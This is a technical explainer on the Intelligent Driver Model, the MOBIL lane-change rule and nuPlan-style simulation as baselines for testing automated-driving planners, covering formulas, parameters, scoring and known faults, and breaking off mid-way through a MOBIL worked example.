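# The Intelligent Driver Model, MOBIL and utility-based planners as baselines for automated-driving decisions

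## What it means to test a driving decision against a baseline

The planner of an automated car is the software that decides the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Other software gives it the positions of nearby road users, and a controller turns its decisions into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers usually test a new planner in simulation first, since a bad decision on a public road can kill someone. They also run a known method, the baseline, on the same test so they can compare its score with the new planner's.

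Three baselines are common. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), published in 2000, is a car-following model, a formula that gives a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. MOBIL, from 2007, is a lane-change rule that compares the accelerations of the cars involved before and after a change. Utility-based planners score several candidate manoeuvres with a numerical function and carry out the best one. All three are hand-written, while the newer methods that compete with them are mostly learned planners, of two main kinds. Imitation learning fits a planner to recordings of human driving. Reinforcement learning adjusts a planner by trial and error in a simulator to increase a reward, such as one for progress without collisions.

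Lane changes cause much of the difficulty in this field. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) separates mandatory changes, which the route requires, from discretionary ones, which only improve the driver's conditions. Overtaking a slow lorry is discretionary, while leaving an on-ramp is mandatory because the car has to be in the main lane before the ramp ends. A car that misses a mandatory change has failed at its task, whereas a poor discretionary change only loses a little time. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that creeping along the ramp until a large gap appears is safer but holds everyone up.

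### One simulated run

nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, shows how such a test works. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which they searched for 73 types of situation. One type is following a car: the ego vehicle (the car whose planner is on test) travels faster than 3.5 m/s with a moving car less than 7.5 m ahead in its lane.

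The simulator places the ego vehicle and everything around it at their recorded positions and speeds, then runs for 15 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the planner receives the map, the route and the exact state of the surrounding road users, with no sensor errors, and returns a trajectory, a series of future positions and headings. A simulated controller follows that trajectory using a simple physical model of a car, so proposing movements that no car could make doesn't help a planner. The simulator moves the ego vehicle and the traffic agents (all the other simulated road users) forward by one step and calls the planner again, so most of each trajectory is never driven. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controller uses only the first two seconds of each trajectory.

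When IDM is the planner, a search algorithm picks a sequence of lanes along the route and IDM sets the speed along their centre line, which leaves no steering decision to make.

nuPlan computes a closed-loop score from 0 to 100. The score is zero if the ego vehicle collides with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and could be responsible, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 m against oncoming traffic, or makes almost no progress. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), which covers acceleration, jerk and the rate of turning. Hitting a single traffic cone halves the score.

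Time to collision is the time until the ego vehicle and another object would hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. For a car ahead in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of four seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time is infinite however small the gap, so this measure alone does not detect steady tailgating.

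The weights reflect judgements about what good driving is. A run in which the ego vehicle covers 60% of the distance the human covered, with no other faults, earns (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 87.5 points. A run that covers the full distance but breaks one comfort limit, perhaps through a single hard brake, earns the same score. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving, and that a planner that only stays on the road and avoids collisions may outscore one that tries to drive as people do. Other studies use different measures, such as mean speed or the share of runs in which the car reaches its exit, so a claim that a planner is "better than IDM" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

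### Open loop and closed loop

The run above is a closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's actions change the situation it faces next. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle repeats the human's recorded drive. The planner outputs an action at each moment, and the score depends on how closely that action matches the human's.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners in opposite order, as one nuPlan scene from Dauner and colleagues shows. IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, so it scored badly in open loop, but it stayed safely on the road and scored well in closed loop. A small learned planner predicted the human's lane correctly and got a high open-loop score. Once it controlled the car, its small errors fed into its later inputs, and the car eventually left the road. Imitation learning is prone to this because the recordings contain few examples of how to recover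 from mistakes that the human drivers never made.

Dauner and colleagues also cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², making the car very sluggish. The planner's open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. Open-loop results are therefore weak evidence at best for questions about driving decisions.

### Log replay and reactive traffic

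A closed-loop simulation determines how the ego vehicle moves, but not how the other traffic agents behave. The simplest option is log replay, in which those agents repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. If the planner waits two seconds longer at a green light than the human driver in the recording did, the car behind still sets off at its recorded time and drives into the ego vehicle. nuPlan's scoring does not count this kind of rear-end collision as the planner's fault, but the scene is unrealistic from then on.

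With reactive traffic, the car behind would brake. nuPlan makes traffic reactive by using IDM to drive the other vehicles along their lane centre lines, though pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. This removes many false collisions but introduces a different distortion. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed traffic as excessively aggressive and IDM traffic as unrealistically passive.

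The way a simulator models surrounding traffic can change the score even when the driving stays the same. Dauner and colleagues fed the human's own recorded trajectory to the simulator as if a planner had produced it. It scored 94 with log replay and 80 among IDM traffic, probably because the recorded trajectory could not adjust when the other cars moved differently from the ones the human had responded to.

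### Three jobs for the same model

IDM and MOBIL have three roles in this research. They can be the baseline planner, which drives the ego vehicle in the comparison run. They can control the simulated vehicles around it. They can also be the prediction model inside another planner, which estimates what the surrounding cars would do if the ego vehicle braked or pulled out.

*Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019) used IDM and MOBIL in the surrounding traffic, the new planner's internal simulation and the baseline. The planner drove a 12 m truck on a simulated four-lane highway with about 20 cars, each with its own IDM and MOBIL settings between timid and aggressive. It combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions in the internal simulation before choosing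 one. In one of the two test cases, the truck started in the leftmost lane and had 1,000 m to reach an exit on the right. The baseline for this case controlled the truck's speed with IDM and moved it right whenever MOBIL's safety condition allowed.

The baseline reached the exit in 54% of the 100 test runs, tree search without the network in 70%, and tree search with the network in all of them. Better planning clearly explains some of that gap. In one situation, the truck could reach the exit only by slowing down first and moving in behind a group of cars, but the baseline sped up. But both versions of tree search also had the correct equations for every other car and needed only to estimate each driver's settings by watching. A planner on a real motorway would not have those equations. The 70% result suggests that correct equations are not enough on their own, but the experiment doesn't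 show how tree search with the network would perform without them.

Some evidence suggests that prediction matters a good deal. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, also simulated IDM and MOBIL traffic. They compared two planners that used the correct driver model and differed only in the settings they gave it. One assumed every driver was "normal", while the other knew each driver's true settings. In one scenario, at an average of half a hard-braking action per run, the planner that knew the true settings reached its target lane 9.0 seconds sooner, a 50% reduction.

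Some researchers deliberately give the planner a different driver model from the one that controls the simulated traffic. In *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017), the traffic ran on IDM while the planner predicted it with a cruder motion model, because a planner in the real world would face similar discrepancies. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) examines how quickly performance falls as the planner's model becomes less like the simulated drivers.

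Confusing IDM's role as a planner with its role as simulated traffic leads to bad inferences. Criticism of IDM as unrealistic usually concerns the traffic role and does not show that a car controlled by IDM drives badly. Nor does a high score for IDM as a planner show that it imitates human drivers well. When the baseline planner and the simulated traffic both use IDM, they share assumptions, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage on their own benchmark. The label "IDM-based" is also ambiguous. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner introduced by Dauner and colleagues, uses IDM to generate candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle but predicts other road users' motion by assuming constant speed and direction.

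### What the baseline is there for

A baseline can serve as a minimum that any sensible method should beat. nuPlan includes a planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed, and Hoel and colleagues treat IDM without lane changes as "minimum performance" on their open highway. Losing to such a baseline is more informative than beating it, because a loss points to a fault in the method or in the test, while a win shows only that the method does something useful.

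A baseline can also be the best existing method. Beating it then counts as progress on that test, if the baseline really is the best available and has been set up carefully. The first condition fails surprisingly often. Dauner and colleagues found that plain IDM beat every learned planner they tested in closed loop, at a time when most papers on learned planners compared them only with other learned planners. A planner could therefore be the best learned planner and still do worse than IDM, which many would have called a minimum baseline. The best method also changes, so beating plain IDM today does not make a planner one of the best. PDM-Closed led nuPlan for years until Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, found that CaRL, a reinforcement-learning planner, clearly outperformed it on a set of harder scenarios.

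The most ambitious use of a baseline is to represent a human driver, so that beating it suggests the new planner drives better than people do. This requires evidence that the baseline behaves like people, and for IDM in city traffic that evidence is poor. Hagedorn and colleagues report that IDM agents on nuPlan ended up on average 9.6 m from where the recorded vehicles went, measured over eight seconds, compared with 0.75 m for SMART, a traffic model learned from recordings. Distance from a recording is a harsh test because it penalizes a car for taking a different but reasonable lane, but such a large gap is hard to explain by lane choice alone.

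IDM's origins help to explain this. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, designed it to reproduce traffic jams that detectors had recorded on German freeways. They modelled a single lane and expressly limited the study to phenomena for which lane changes are unimportant. MOBIL later added the lane changes needed to simulate multi-lane traffic. That work required jams to form and spread as they do on real roads, which a model can get right while being wrong about any particular driver. Kesting and colleagues, who include two of IDM's authors, note that traffic models of this type assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Crashes do occur in such simulations, through unstable models or for kinematic reasons, but in their words these "do not have explanatory or predictive power".

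## The Intelligent Driver Model: formula, parameters and limits

IDM's three inputs are the car's own speed v, the gap s from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is its own speed minus the speed of the car ahead. The acceleration is

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here s* is the desired gap:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

The six parameters describe the driver:

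- v₀ is the desired speed, which the driver would choose on an empty road.
- a is the maximum acceleration.
- δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls off as the car nears v₀.
- T is the desired time gap to the car ahead.
- s₀ is the bumper-to-bumper gap in standing traffic.
- b is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration. The second term subtracts more from it as the car nears its desired speed, and the third subtracts more as the gap shrinks. The car brakes when these two terms add up to more than 1.

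The desired gap is the sum of s₀, the distance vT that the car covers in T seconds, and a term that grows with the closing speed. This last term lengthens the desired gap when the car approaches something slower, so the car brakes early. When the car ahead is pulling away, the term is negative and the desired gap is shorter. Treiber and colleagues also included a term that grows with the square root of speed, but set it to zero to keep the model simple, and later versions mostly omit it.

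### Free road, steady following and braking

On an empty road the gap is effectively infinite, the third term vanishes, and the acceleration is a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ]. With the usual δ = 4, a car accelerates at 94% of its maximum at half its desired speed and at 34% at nine tenths. It approaches v₀ more and more slowly without reaching it. With δ = 1 the acceleration would fall linearly with speed, while a very large δ would keep it almost constant up to v₀. Treiber and colleagues chose 4 as a realistic value between these extremes.

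In steady following, both cars hold the same speed and nobody accelerates. Setting dv/dt and Δv to zero and solving for the gap gives

s = (s₀ + vT)/√(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

Well below the desired speed, the square root is close to 1 and the car keeps about the gap its parameters suggest, but near the desired speed the gap grows much larger. If a driver with v₀ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), T = 1.5 s and s₀ = 2 m follows a car at 30 m/s, the parameters suggest a gap of 47 m, but the car settles at 80 m, a time gap of 2.6 seconds. This happens because the formula subtracts both a speed term and a gap term from 1. Near v₀ the speed term alone removes most of the 1, so even a small gap term makes the car brake. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, list unrealistic steady gaps among the model's known faults and describe variants that remove them. For a baseline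 planner, the fault matters most when traffic moves just under the speed limit, because the car then follows at much more than its stated time gap.

The braking case explains the odd-looking term vΔv/(2√(ab)). Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle, so that Δv = v, and is moving fast enough that this term dominates the desired gap. The braking part of the formula, a(s*/s)², then reduces to v⁴/(4bs²). The constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle, from basic kinematics, is k = v²/(2s). Substituting k gives

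braking = k²/b = k × (k/b)

If k is less than the comfortable deceleration b, the factor k/b is below 1 and the car brakes more gently than the kinematic minimum, so it uses up its distance too fast and k rises. If k is greater than b, the car brakes harder than the minimum and k falls. Either way, k moves towards b, and the car ends up braking at about the comfortable rate. With b = 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s with 200 m to go has k = 1 m/s² and a braking term of 0.5 m/s². If the obstacle first appears at 50 m, k is 4 m/s² and the braking term is 8 m/s². Treiber and colleagues describe the second case as drivers overreacting to get an emergency back under control. They show that the stabilizing effect disappears if the exponent on the gap term is 1 or less instead of 2.

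A car can also be too close to the car ahead when both are travelling at the same speed. The desired gap is then s₀ + vT, and the braking term grows with the inverse square of the actual gap, so halving the gap quadruples the braking. Treiber and colleagues simulated a car at 40.5 km/h that started 10 m behind a queue, although its equilibrium gap was 20 m. The car dropped back smoothly to 20 m, but when they raised b to 10 m/s², it overshot and oscillated.

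### Which driver the parameters describe

The 2000 paper gave every car the same parameters. In their 2008 chapter, Kesting and colleagues proposed separate values for normal, timid and aggressive car drivers and for a truck. The last row of the table comes from the steady-following formula.

| Parameter | 2000 paper | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 120 | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
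| Time gap T (s) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standing gap s₀ (m) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 1.67 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Steady gap at 20 m/s (m) | 36 | 34 | 47 | 22 | 63 |

The main change from the 2000 parameters to the later "normal" driver is in the maximum acceleration, which nearly doubles from 0.73 to 1.4 m/s². A car takes 45 seconds to get from rest to 100 km/h with the lower value and 23 seconds with the higher one. Treiber and colleagues knew that an average car could do it in 10 to 20 seconds, but defended the lower value as typical of everyday driving. A planner that used it would pull away slowly at every traffic light and lose progress points on a benchmark such as nuPlan.

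If the normal driver is doing 25 m/s, 50 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 37.5 + 37.4, or 76.9 m, about one and a half times the actual gap. The speed term is 0.75⁴ = 0.32 and the gap term is (76.9/50)² = 2.36, so the acceleration is 1.4 × (1 − 0.32 − 2.36), which is braking at about 2.35 m/s². This is firm braking, since a constant 0.25 m/s² would be enough to avoid touching the car ahead if that car kept its speed. The formula gives the higher value because it also acts to restore the time gap.

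The same situation shows that braking can exceed b. The timid driver, with a comfortable deceleration of 1 m/s², brakes at 4.6 m/s², while the aggressive driver, with 3 m/s², brakes at less than 0.5 m/s². A driver with a low b wants to start braking from further away, so at 50 m the timid driver is already late. The values from 2000 give 2.34 m/s², almost the same as the normal driver's braking, because the effects of the lower acceleration and the longer desired gap nearly cancel out. Without its parameter values, "IDM" could refer to any of these drivers.

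### What the 2000 paper tested

Treiber and colleagues used one-minute averages of vehicle counts and speeds from detectors on stretches of German freeways: the A5 near Frankfurt in both directions, the A9 near Munich and the A8 from Munich towards Salzburg. They fed the simulation only the traffic at the two ends of each stretch, up to 13 km apart, and checked whether the right kind of jam formed in between. To create a bottleneck, they raised the time gap T on part of the road and left the other parameters unchanged.

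On 6 August 1998, for example, traffic on the southbound A5 broke down, apparently because an incident had closed a lane. In the simulation, T jumped from 1.6 to 5 seconds there and then fell to 2.8 over the next 70 minutes. The simulated jam behaved much like the real one. Its front stayed at the incident while its tail grew backwards, and once the road was clear the front also moved backwards, at about 15 km/h. However, the simulated waves inside the jam had a period of about 3 minutes, compared with 8 in the data. On the A9, where traffic broke down almost every weekday, the simulated waves came every 8 to 10 minutes and the real ones every 12. For the northbound A5, simulations using the measured flows gave no satisfactory result, so the researchers showed only that an artificial constant inflow could produce the same type of pattern.

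The evidence supports their claim of qualitative agreement, but it covers only jams. A decade later, *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) set out nine recurring features of congestion for testing traffic models. All nine concern where jams form, how they move and how the waves inside them grow.

The model has a known error even in car-following, the task it was designed for. In experiments with lines of real cars, speed fluctuations grow quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly further back. Zhou and colleagues report that in IDM the fluctuations instead grow at an increasing rate along the line, which they attribute partly to the model having no randomness. The model is still widely used, and by May 2025 the 2000 paper had 3,458 citations, the most of any classic car-following model that Zhou and colleagues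 counted.

### When a car cuts in

In a single lane, the gap to the car ahead changes smoothly. When another car cuts in, the gap drops instantly and the formula produces excessive braking. If the normal driver is again travelling at 25 m/s and a car at the same speed pulls in 10 m ahead, the desired gap is 39.5 m, almost four times the actual gap, and the gap term is 15.6. The resulting deceleration is about 21 m/s², more than twice the roughly 9 m/s² that Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, gives for emergency braking on a dry road.

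When a car cuts in ahead and the gap is not shrinking, most drivers would ease off and let the gap open, because a collision would require the new car to brake hard for no reason. IDM's braking term, however, allows for the car ahead making a full emergency stop at any moment.

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, corrected this with a second, more optimistic calculation. It assumes that both cars will hold their present acceleration for the next few seconds, that the driver reacts at once and that any gap above zero is acceptable. The highest acceleration that avoids a crash under those assumptions, C, depends on what the car ahead is doing:

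- If it holds a steady speed, C is −Δv²/(2s) when the follower is closing in and zero otherwise.
- If it is speeding up or slowing down, its acceleration (counted only up to the follower's own maximum a) is added to that.
- If it is braking hard enough to come to a stop first, the follower has to stop within the gap plus the leader's own stopping distance, and C is the deceleration that achieves this.

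C can't drive a car alone. At equal speeds it is zero however small the gap, so a car that used it would tailgate for ever. The enhanced model therefore uses it to judge whether the original IDM acceleration, A, is an overreaction. If A is no lower than C, the model uses A. Otherwise the acceleration is

(1 − c)A + c[C + b tanh((A − C)/b)]

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the expression in square brackets can never be more than b below C. The new parameter c, the paper's "coolness factor", is 0.99. When c = 0, the formula reduces to plain IDM.

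In the cut-in above, A is −20.9 m/s² and C is zero, so the enhanced model brakes at about 2.2 m/s². Nearly all of that comes from the comfortable deceleration, and the remaining 0.2 m/s² (approximately) is 1% of A.

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing simulated two cut-ins, each 10 m ahead of the follower, with braking limited to 8 m/s². In the milder case, the follower and the car cutting in were both doing 80 km/h. The IDM car braked at the 8 m/s² limit, while the enhanced version braked at no more than around 2 m/s². They slowed by nearly the same amount, the IDM car to 68 km/h and the enhanced car to 69. In the harsher case, the follower was doing 110 km/h and had to brake hard to avoid a crash. The IDM formula initially gives a deceleration of more than 200 m/s² and the enhanced one about 7.6, but the limit meant both cars began with similar emergency braking. The enhanced car eased off sooner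 and came within 4 m of the car ahead, compared with 5.5 m for IDM.

That is a reasonable trade-off for avoiding emergency stops in ordinary traffic, and the developers put a version of the model, with further confidential changes, into real test cars. The model needs a fourth measurement, the acceleration of the car ahead. The difference between 2 and 8 m/s² is large enough to change a comfort score or cause trouble for the cars behind, so when comparing planners, it matters which version a study means by "IDM".

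### How far "collision-free" holds

Treiber and colleagues described the IDM as collision-free, and many later papers repeat the claim. It is well supported for ordinary car-following. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) simulated several models on 60 recorded car-following sequences. IDM had no collisions, while two models without a hard minimum gap each hit the car ahead in two sequences.

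Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, also proved that the gap always stays above some positive minimum, which depends on the starting gap, the closing speed and how hard the car ahead brakes. The proof assumes that the car ahead never reverses and that the equations have a solution for the whole period. It also relies on the equations as written, with continuous time, instant reactions and unlimited braking. Each of these three conditions fails in a simulator, a real car or both.

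The model's assumption of continuous time is the easiest to overlook. A simulator calculates the acceleration once per step and holds it until the next. In the simplest scheme, explicit Euler, the car moves through each step at its starting speed. A car doing 10 m/s covers 1 m in a step of 0.1 s, so if a stopped car is half a metre ahead, the two overlap before any braking takes effect. Jin cites a proof that explicit schemes can produce collisions with a stopped car that the continuous equations avoid, and recommends updating the speed first and then moving the car at the new speed. Zhou and colleagues prefer the ballistic update, which assumes constant acceleration within each step, because it gives the best accuracy for the computing time. Either method should do at ordinary gaps and short steps, but only Jin's is guaranteed to prevent collisions.

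The IDM formula does not include reaction time. T, which can be mistaken for one, is a preferred distance expressed in seconds. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing point out that IDM would stay free of crashes even with T set to zero, because it reacts without delay. People react with a delay, yet many drive less than a second behind the car ahead without crashing, largely because they anticipate. Extended versions of IDM add a reaction time, errors in judging distance and attention to several cars ahead, and Zhou and colleagues report that anticipation can offset the instability caused by the delay. An automated car also has delays in sensing and braking. IDM planners tested on nuPlan receive exact inputs, so their results do not reflect the sensing delay.

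The guarantee depends mostly on the remaining assumption, unlimited braking. Zhou and colleagues state that the guarantee holds as long as the situation stays within physical braking limits. In single-lane traffic it usually does, because an IDM car starts to slow down long before it needs to. A cut-in can push the required braking past those limits. The proof covers any positive starting gap, including one that another car has just created, but it may rely on a deceleration of 200 m/s² to keep that gap open.

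Researchers therefore often cap the braking. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024), which tests methods for finding rare crashes, caps it at 4.5 m/s² to make IDM more realistic. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) uses 4 m/s². A cap makes the car physically plausible but also makes crashes possible, and which crashes occur depends on its value. Suppose a car pulls in 10 m ahead and holds its speed. With a cap of 8 m/s², the follower avoids a crash if the closing speed is below about 46 km/h, but with a cap of 4 m/s², the limit drops to 32 km/h. In the severe cut-in that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing simulated, the closing speed was 30 km/h, and a 4 m/s² cap would have left a gap of 1.3 m instead of 5.5 m. Two studies with identical IDM parameters could report quite different crash rates just because they use different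 caps.

Clipping doesn't prevent the overreaction either. In the mild cut-in, the clipped car still brakes as hard as its cap allows, even though lifting off the accelerator would almost be enough. And if the cap leads to a crash, the equations don't detect it. Albeaik and colleagues simulated a follower moving at 5 m/s, 1.5 m behind a car that was just setting off, with braking capped at 1 m/s². The follower passed through the other car and came out in front, braking the whole time. A real car with such weak brakes would have crashed too, so the cap isn't at fault, but a simulator has to check separately for overlapping vehicles.

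Zhou and colleagues conclude that IDM's freedom from collisions makes it attractive for driver-assistance systems but unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. The second point matters more for comparing planners, because an IDM baseline with no cap on deceleration may avoid hitting the car ahead partly by braking harder than any real car can.

### Cars that reverse, and other faults

A stationary car can be too close to the one ahead, for instance after another car cuts into the queue. When v = 0 and the gap s is smaller than s₀, the formula reduces to a[1 − (s₀/s)²], which is negative, so the car reverses until the gap reaches s₀. If s₀ is 2 m and the gap is 1.5 m, a driver would wait, but the IDM car backs up, possibly into the car behind.

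In one simulation by Albeaik and colleagues, with a starting gap of 1 m, the reversing speed grew to infinity after about 1.06 seconds, and the equations had no solution beyond that point. This happens because, with δ = 4, the speed term (v/v₀)^δ is positive whichever way the car is moving, so once the car reverses faster than its desired speed, the formula makes it reverse even faster.

The simulation used a desired speed of 1 m/s, and their general proof of the runaway also requires v₀ to be below s₀/(1.01T), which is about 1.2 m/s for the 2000 parameters. They don't show that it happens at normal road speeds. Reversing needs only a gap smaller than s₀, and they expect such starting conditions to arise often in simulations with lane changes and on-ramps. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which simulates what happens when a remotely driven car loses its connection, corrects for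 both unbounded decelerations and reversing vehicles.

Jin shows that the car can roll back even after an ordinary approach to a stopped vehicle. Close to the stopping point, the equations behave like a damped spring, so the car overshoots its final position and returns. It rolls back unless T² is at least 2s₀/a. Neither the 2000 values nor the 2008 values for normal, timid and truck drivers meet this condition, while the 2008 values for the aggressive driver meet it exactly. The effect is small, since with the 2000 values each swing is about a twentieth of the one before. It is unlikely to change a planner's score much, but it can still cause errors in a simulator that assumes cars never reverse.

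Albeaik and colleagues compare several repairs:

- **Treating negative speeds as zero.** The car stays put, but the speed variable inside the model goes on falling and has to climb back above zero before the car can move. The follower sets off late and leaves too large a gap.
- **Also capping the deceleration.** The equations now always have a solution, but the follower can pass through the car ahead, as above.
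- **Stopping the speed-dependent part of the desired gap from going negative.** This is common, and Zhou and colleagues build it into their statement of IDM. A stationary car inside s₀ still reverses.
- **Fading out the gap term as the car's speed approaches zero.** The follower no longer reverses and sets off promptly. But someone has to choose the fading function, and the proof that it works assumes that the car ahead never stops, which excludes the ordinary traffic queue.
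- **Setting the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and closer than s₀.** This prevents reversing, keeps the guaranteed minimum gap and adds no parameters.

The last option is the best for most purposes. In the three test scenarios, it kept nearly the same average gap as the fading method, and it needs one extra line of code.

IDM also brakes too hard when the car is above its desired speed, such as after entering a lower speed limit. At twice the desired speed, the free-road term alone gives an acceleration of −15a, which is a deceleration of 21 m/s² for the normal driver. In a more typical case, a driver who enters a 50 km/h zone at 70 km/h brakes at about 4 m/s² even with no car ahead. In their 2008 chapter, Kesting and colleagues replace the free-road acceleration above v₀ with −b[1 − (v₀/v)^δ], so that free-road braking never exceeds the comfortable deceleration b. With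 this change, the driver entering the 50 km/h zone brakes at 1.5 m/s².

The opposite complaint is that IDM brakes too early. When a car is travelling at exactly its desired speed, the free-road part is zero, so any obstacle ahead, however distant, produces some braking. Jin repeated the 2000 paper's simulation of a car approaching a standing obstacle at 120 km/h and found that the car began to slow down more than 1,000 m away. By Jin's calculation, a driver with a one-second reaction time and the same comfortable deceleration needs about 366 m. The 1,000 m figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the formula gives a deceleration of only about 0.23 m/s² at that distance, less than that of a real car coasting in gear. Jin's practical worry is about traffic lights, whose timing assumes human braking distances. A car that slows down for a red light far earlier than the drivers around it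 could well surprise them.

### What the formula leaves out

IDM responds only to v, s and Δv. It has no input for adjacent lanes, so its acceleration doesn't depend on whether overtaking is possible or whether a car alongside is about to move over. It also has no input for the car behind, so an IDM car brakes just as hard with a lorry close behind as with nothing behind. The original version doesn't use the brake lights of the car ahead, so it reacts to braking only once the closing speed has changed.

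The formula also depends on other software to decide which car is "the car ahead". In a single lane there is only one candidate, but where two lanes merge, the relevant car may be in the other lane, slightly ahead or behind, and the result depends on when the software starts to count it as the leader. If that happens only after the car has crossed the lane marking, IDM treats every merge as a sudden cut-in. Zhou and colleagues list merging, lane changes and obstacle avoidance among the situations in which the model departs from real behaviour.

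Crossing traffic is harder to handle because a car coming from the side has no gap or closing speed of the kind the formula needs. Programmers can place an imaginary stationary car at a stop line or at the point where two paths cross. IDM then brings the vehicle to a smooth stop behind it, as it would at a red light. But the formula doesn't include right of way, so another rule must determine whether to place the imaginary car and when to remove it.

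## The MOBIL lane-change rule: safety, incentive and politeness

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published MOBIL in 2007 as a supplement to car-following models such as IDM, and it is still a standard choice. *FORESEE* (2026) develops a lane-change model for cars that share data by radio and uses MOBIL as its reference for cars that don't.

MOBIL's before-and-after comparison covers the ego vehicle, the new follower (the vehicle that would be directly behind it in the target lane) and the old follower (the vehicle directly behind it now).

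### The two criteria

Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write the rule as two inequalities. The safety criterion is

aₙ′ ≥ −b_safe

where aₙ′ is the new follower's acceleration after the change. Kesting and colleagues put b_safe at about 4 m/s², so the ego vehicle stays where it is if moving would make the new follower brake harder than that. The incentive criterion is

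(aₑ′ − aₑ) + p[(aₙ′ − aₙ) + (aₒ′ − aₒ)] > threshold

Here aₑ, aₙ and aₒ are the current accelerations of the ego vehicle, the new follower and the old follower, and a prime marks the value after the lane change. The first bracket is the ego vehicle's gain. The square bracket is the two followers' combined gain or loss, weighted by the politeness factor p.

The threshold prevents lane changes for trivial gains. It is usually 0.1 or 0.2 m/s², and the politeness factor p is usually between 0 and 0.5. The threshold shouldn't exceed the car's maximum acceleration, because a car following steadily has zero acceleration and can gain at most that maximum by moving to an empty lane. With a higher threshold, it would never change lanes for its own benefit.

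Every acceleration in both criteria comes from the car-following model, usually IDM. The program evaluates the formula for each car twice, once with its present leader and once with the leader it would have after the change. Many other lane-change rules use gap acceptance, which compares the available space with a minimum. Treiber and Kesting reject minimum gaps that depend only on speed, because the speed difference between the cars matters too. IDM already includes that difference, so MOBIL needs no separate table of acceptable gaps. For an ego vehicle at 25 m/s and a new follower with the "normal" IDM values, a b_safe of 4 m/s² implies these minimum gaps:

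| New follower's speed (m/s) | Smallest gap allowed (m) | The same gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 51 | 1.7 |

The follower's desired time gap is 1.5 seconds in every row. MOBIL therefore lets the ego vehicle pull in ahead of the follower at a much shorter gap than the follower would choose, unless the follower is catching up quickly.

Treiber and Kesting also argue that adding MOBIL to a collision-free car-following model keeps it collision-free. This holds only under all the conditions of IDM's own guarantee, including unlimited braking, and only with accurate measurements. In *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to the ego vehicle's observations. The vehicle had 8 collisions in 100 runs when MOBIL chose its lanes.

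When two vehicles are side by side, the gap between them is negative. Treiber and Kesting require the acceleration model to return prohibitive braking in this case, but IDM squares the gap and so loses the minus sign. Suppose a car at 5 m/s is level with the front of a 12 m lorry moving at the same speed. The gap to the lorry's rear bumper is −12 m, and IDM returns an acceleration of about +0.5 m/s² instead of braking. A program therefore has to check for overlap before it applies the safety or incentive criterion.

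### A worked example

The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m to a car doing 24 m/s. In the target lane, the nearest car ahead is 60 m away and the nearest car behind is 35 m away, both at 27 m/s. There is no old follower, every car is 5 m long, and every driver has the "normal" IDM values. IDM gives these accelerations in m/s²:

| Car | If the ego vehicle stays | If it moves | Change |
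|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | −0.28 | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| New follower | +0.54 | −3.13 | −3.68 |

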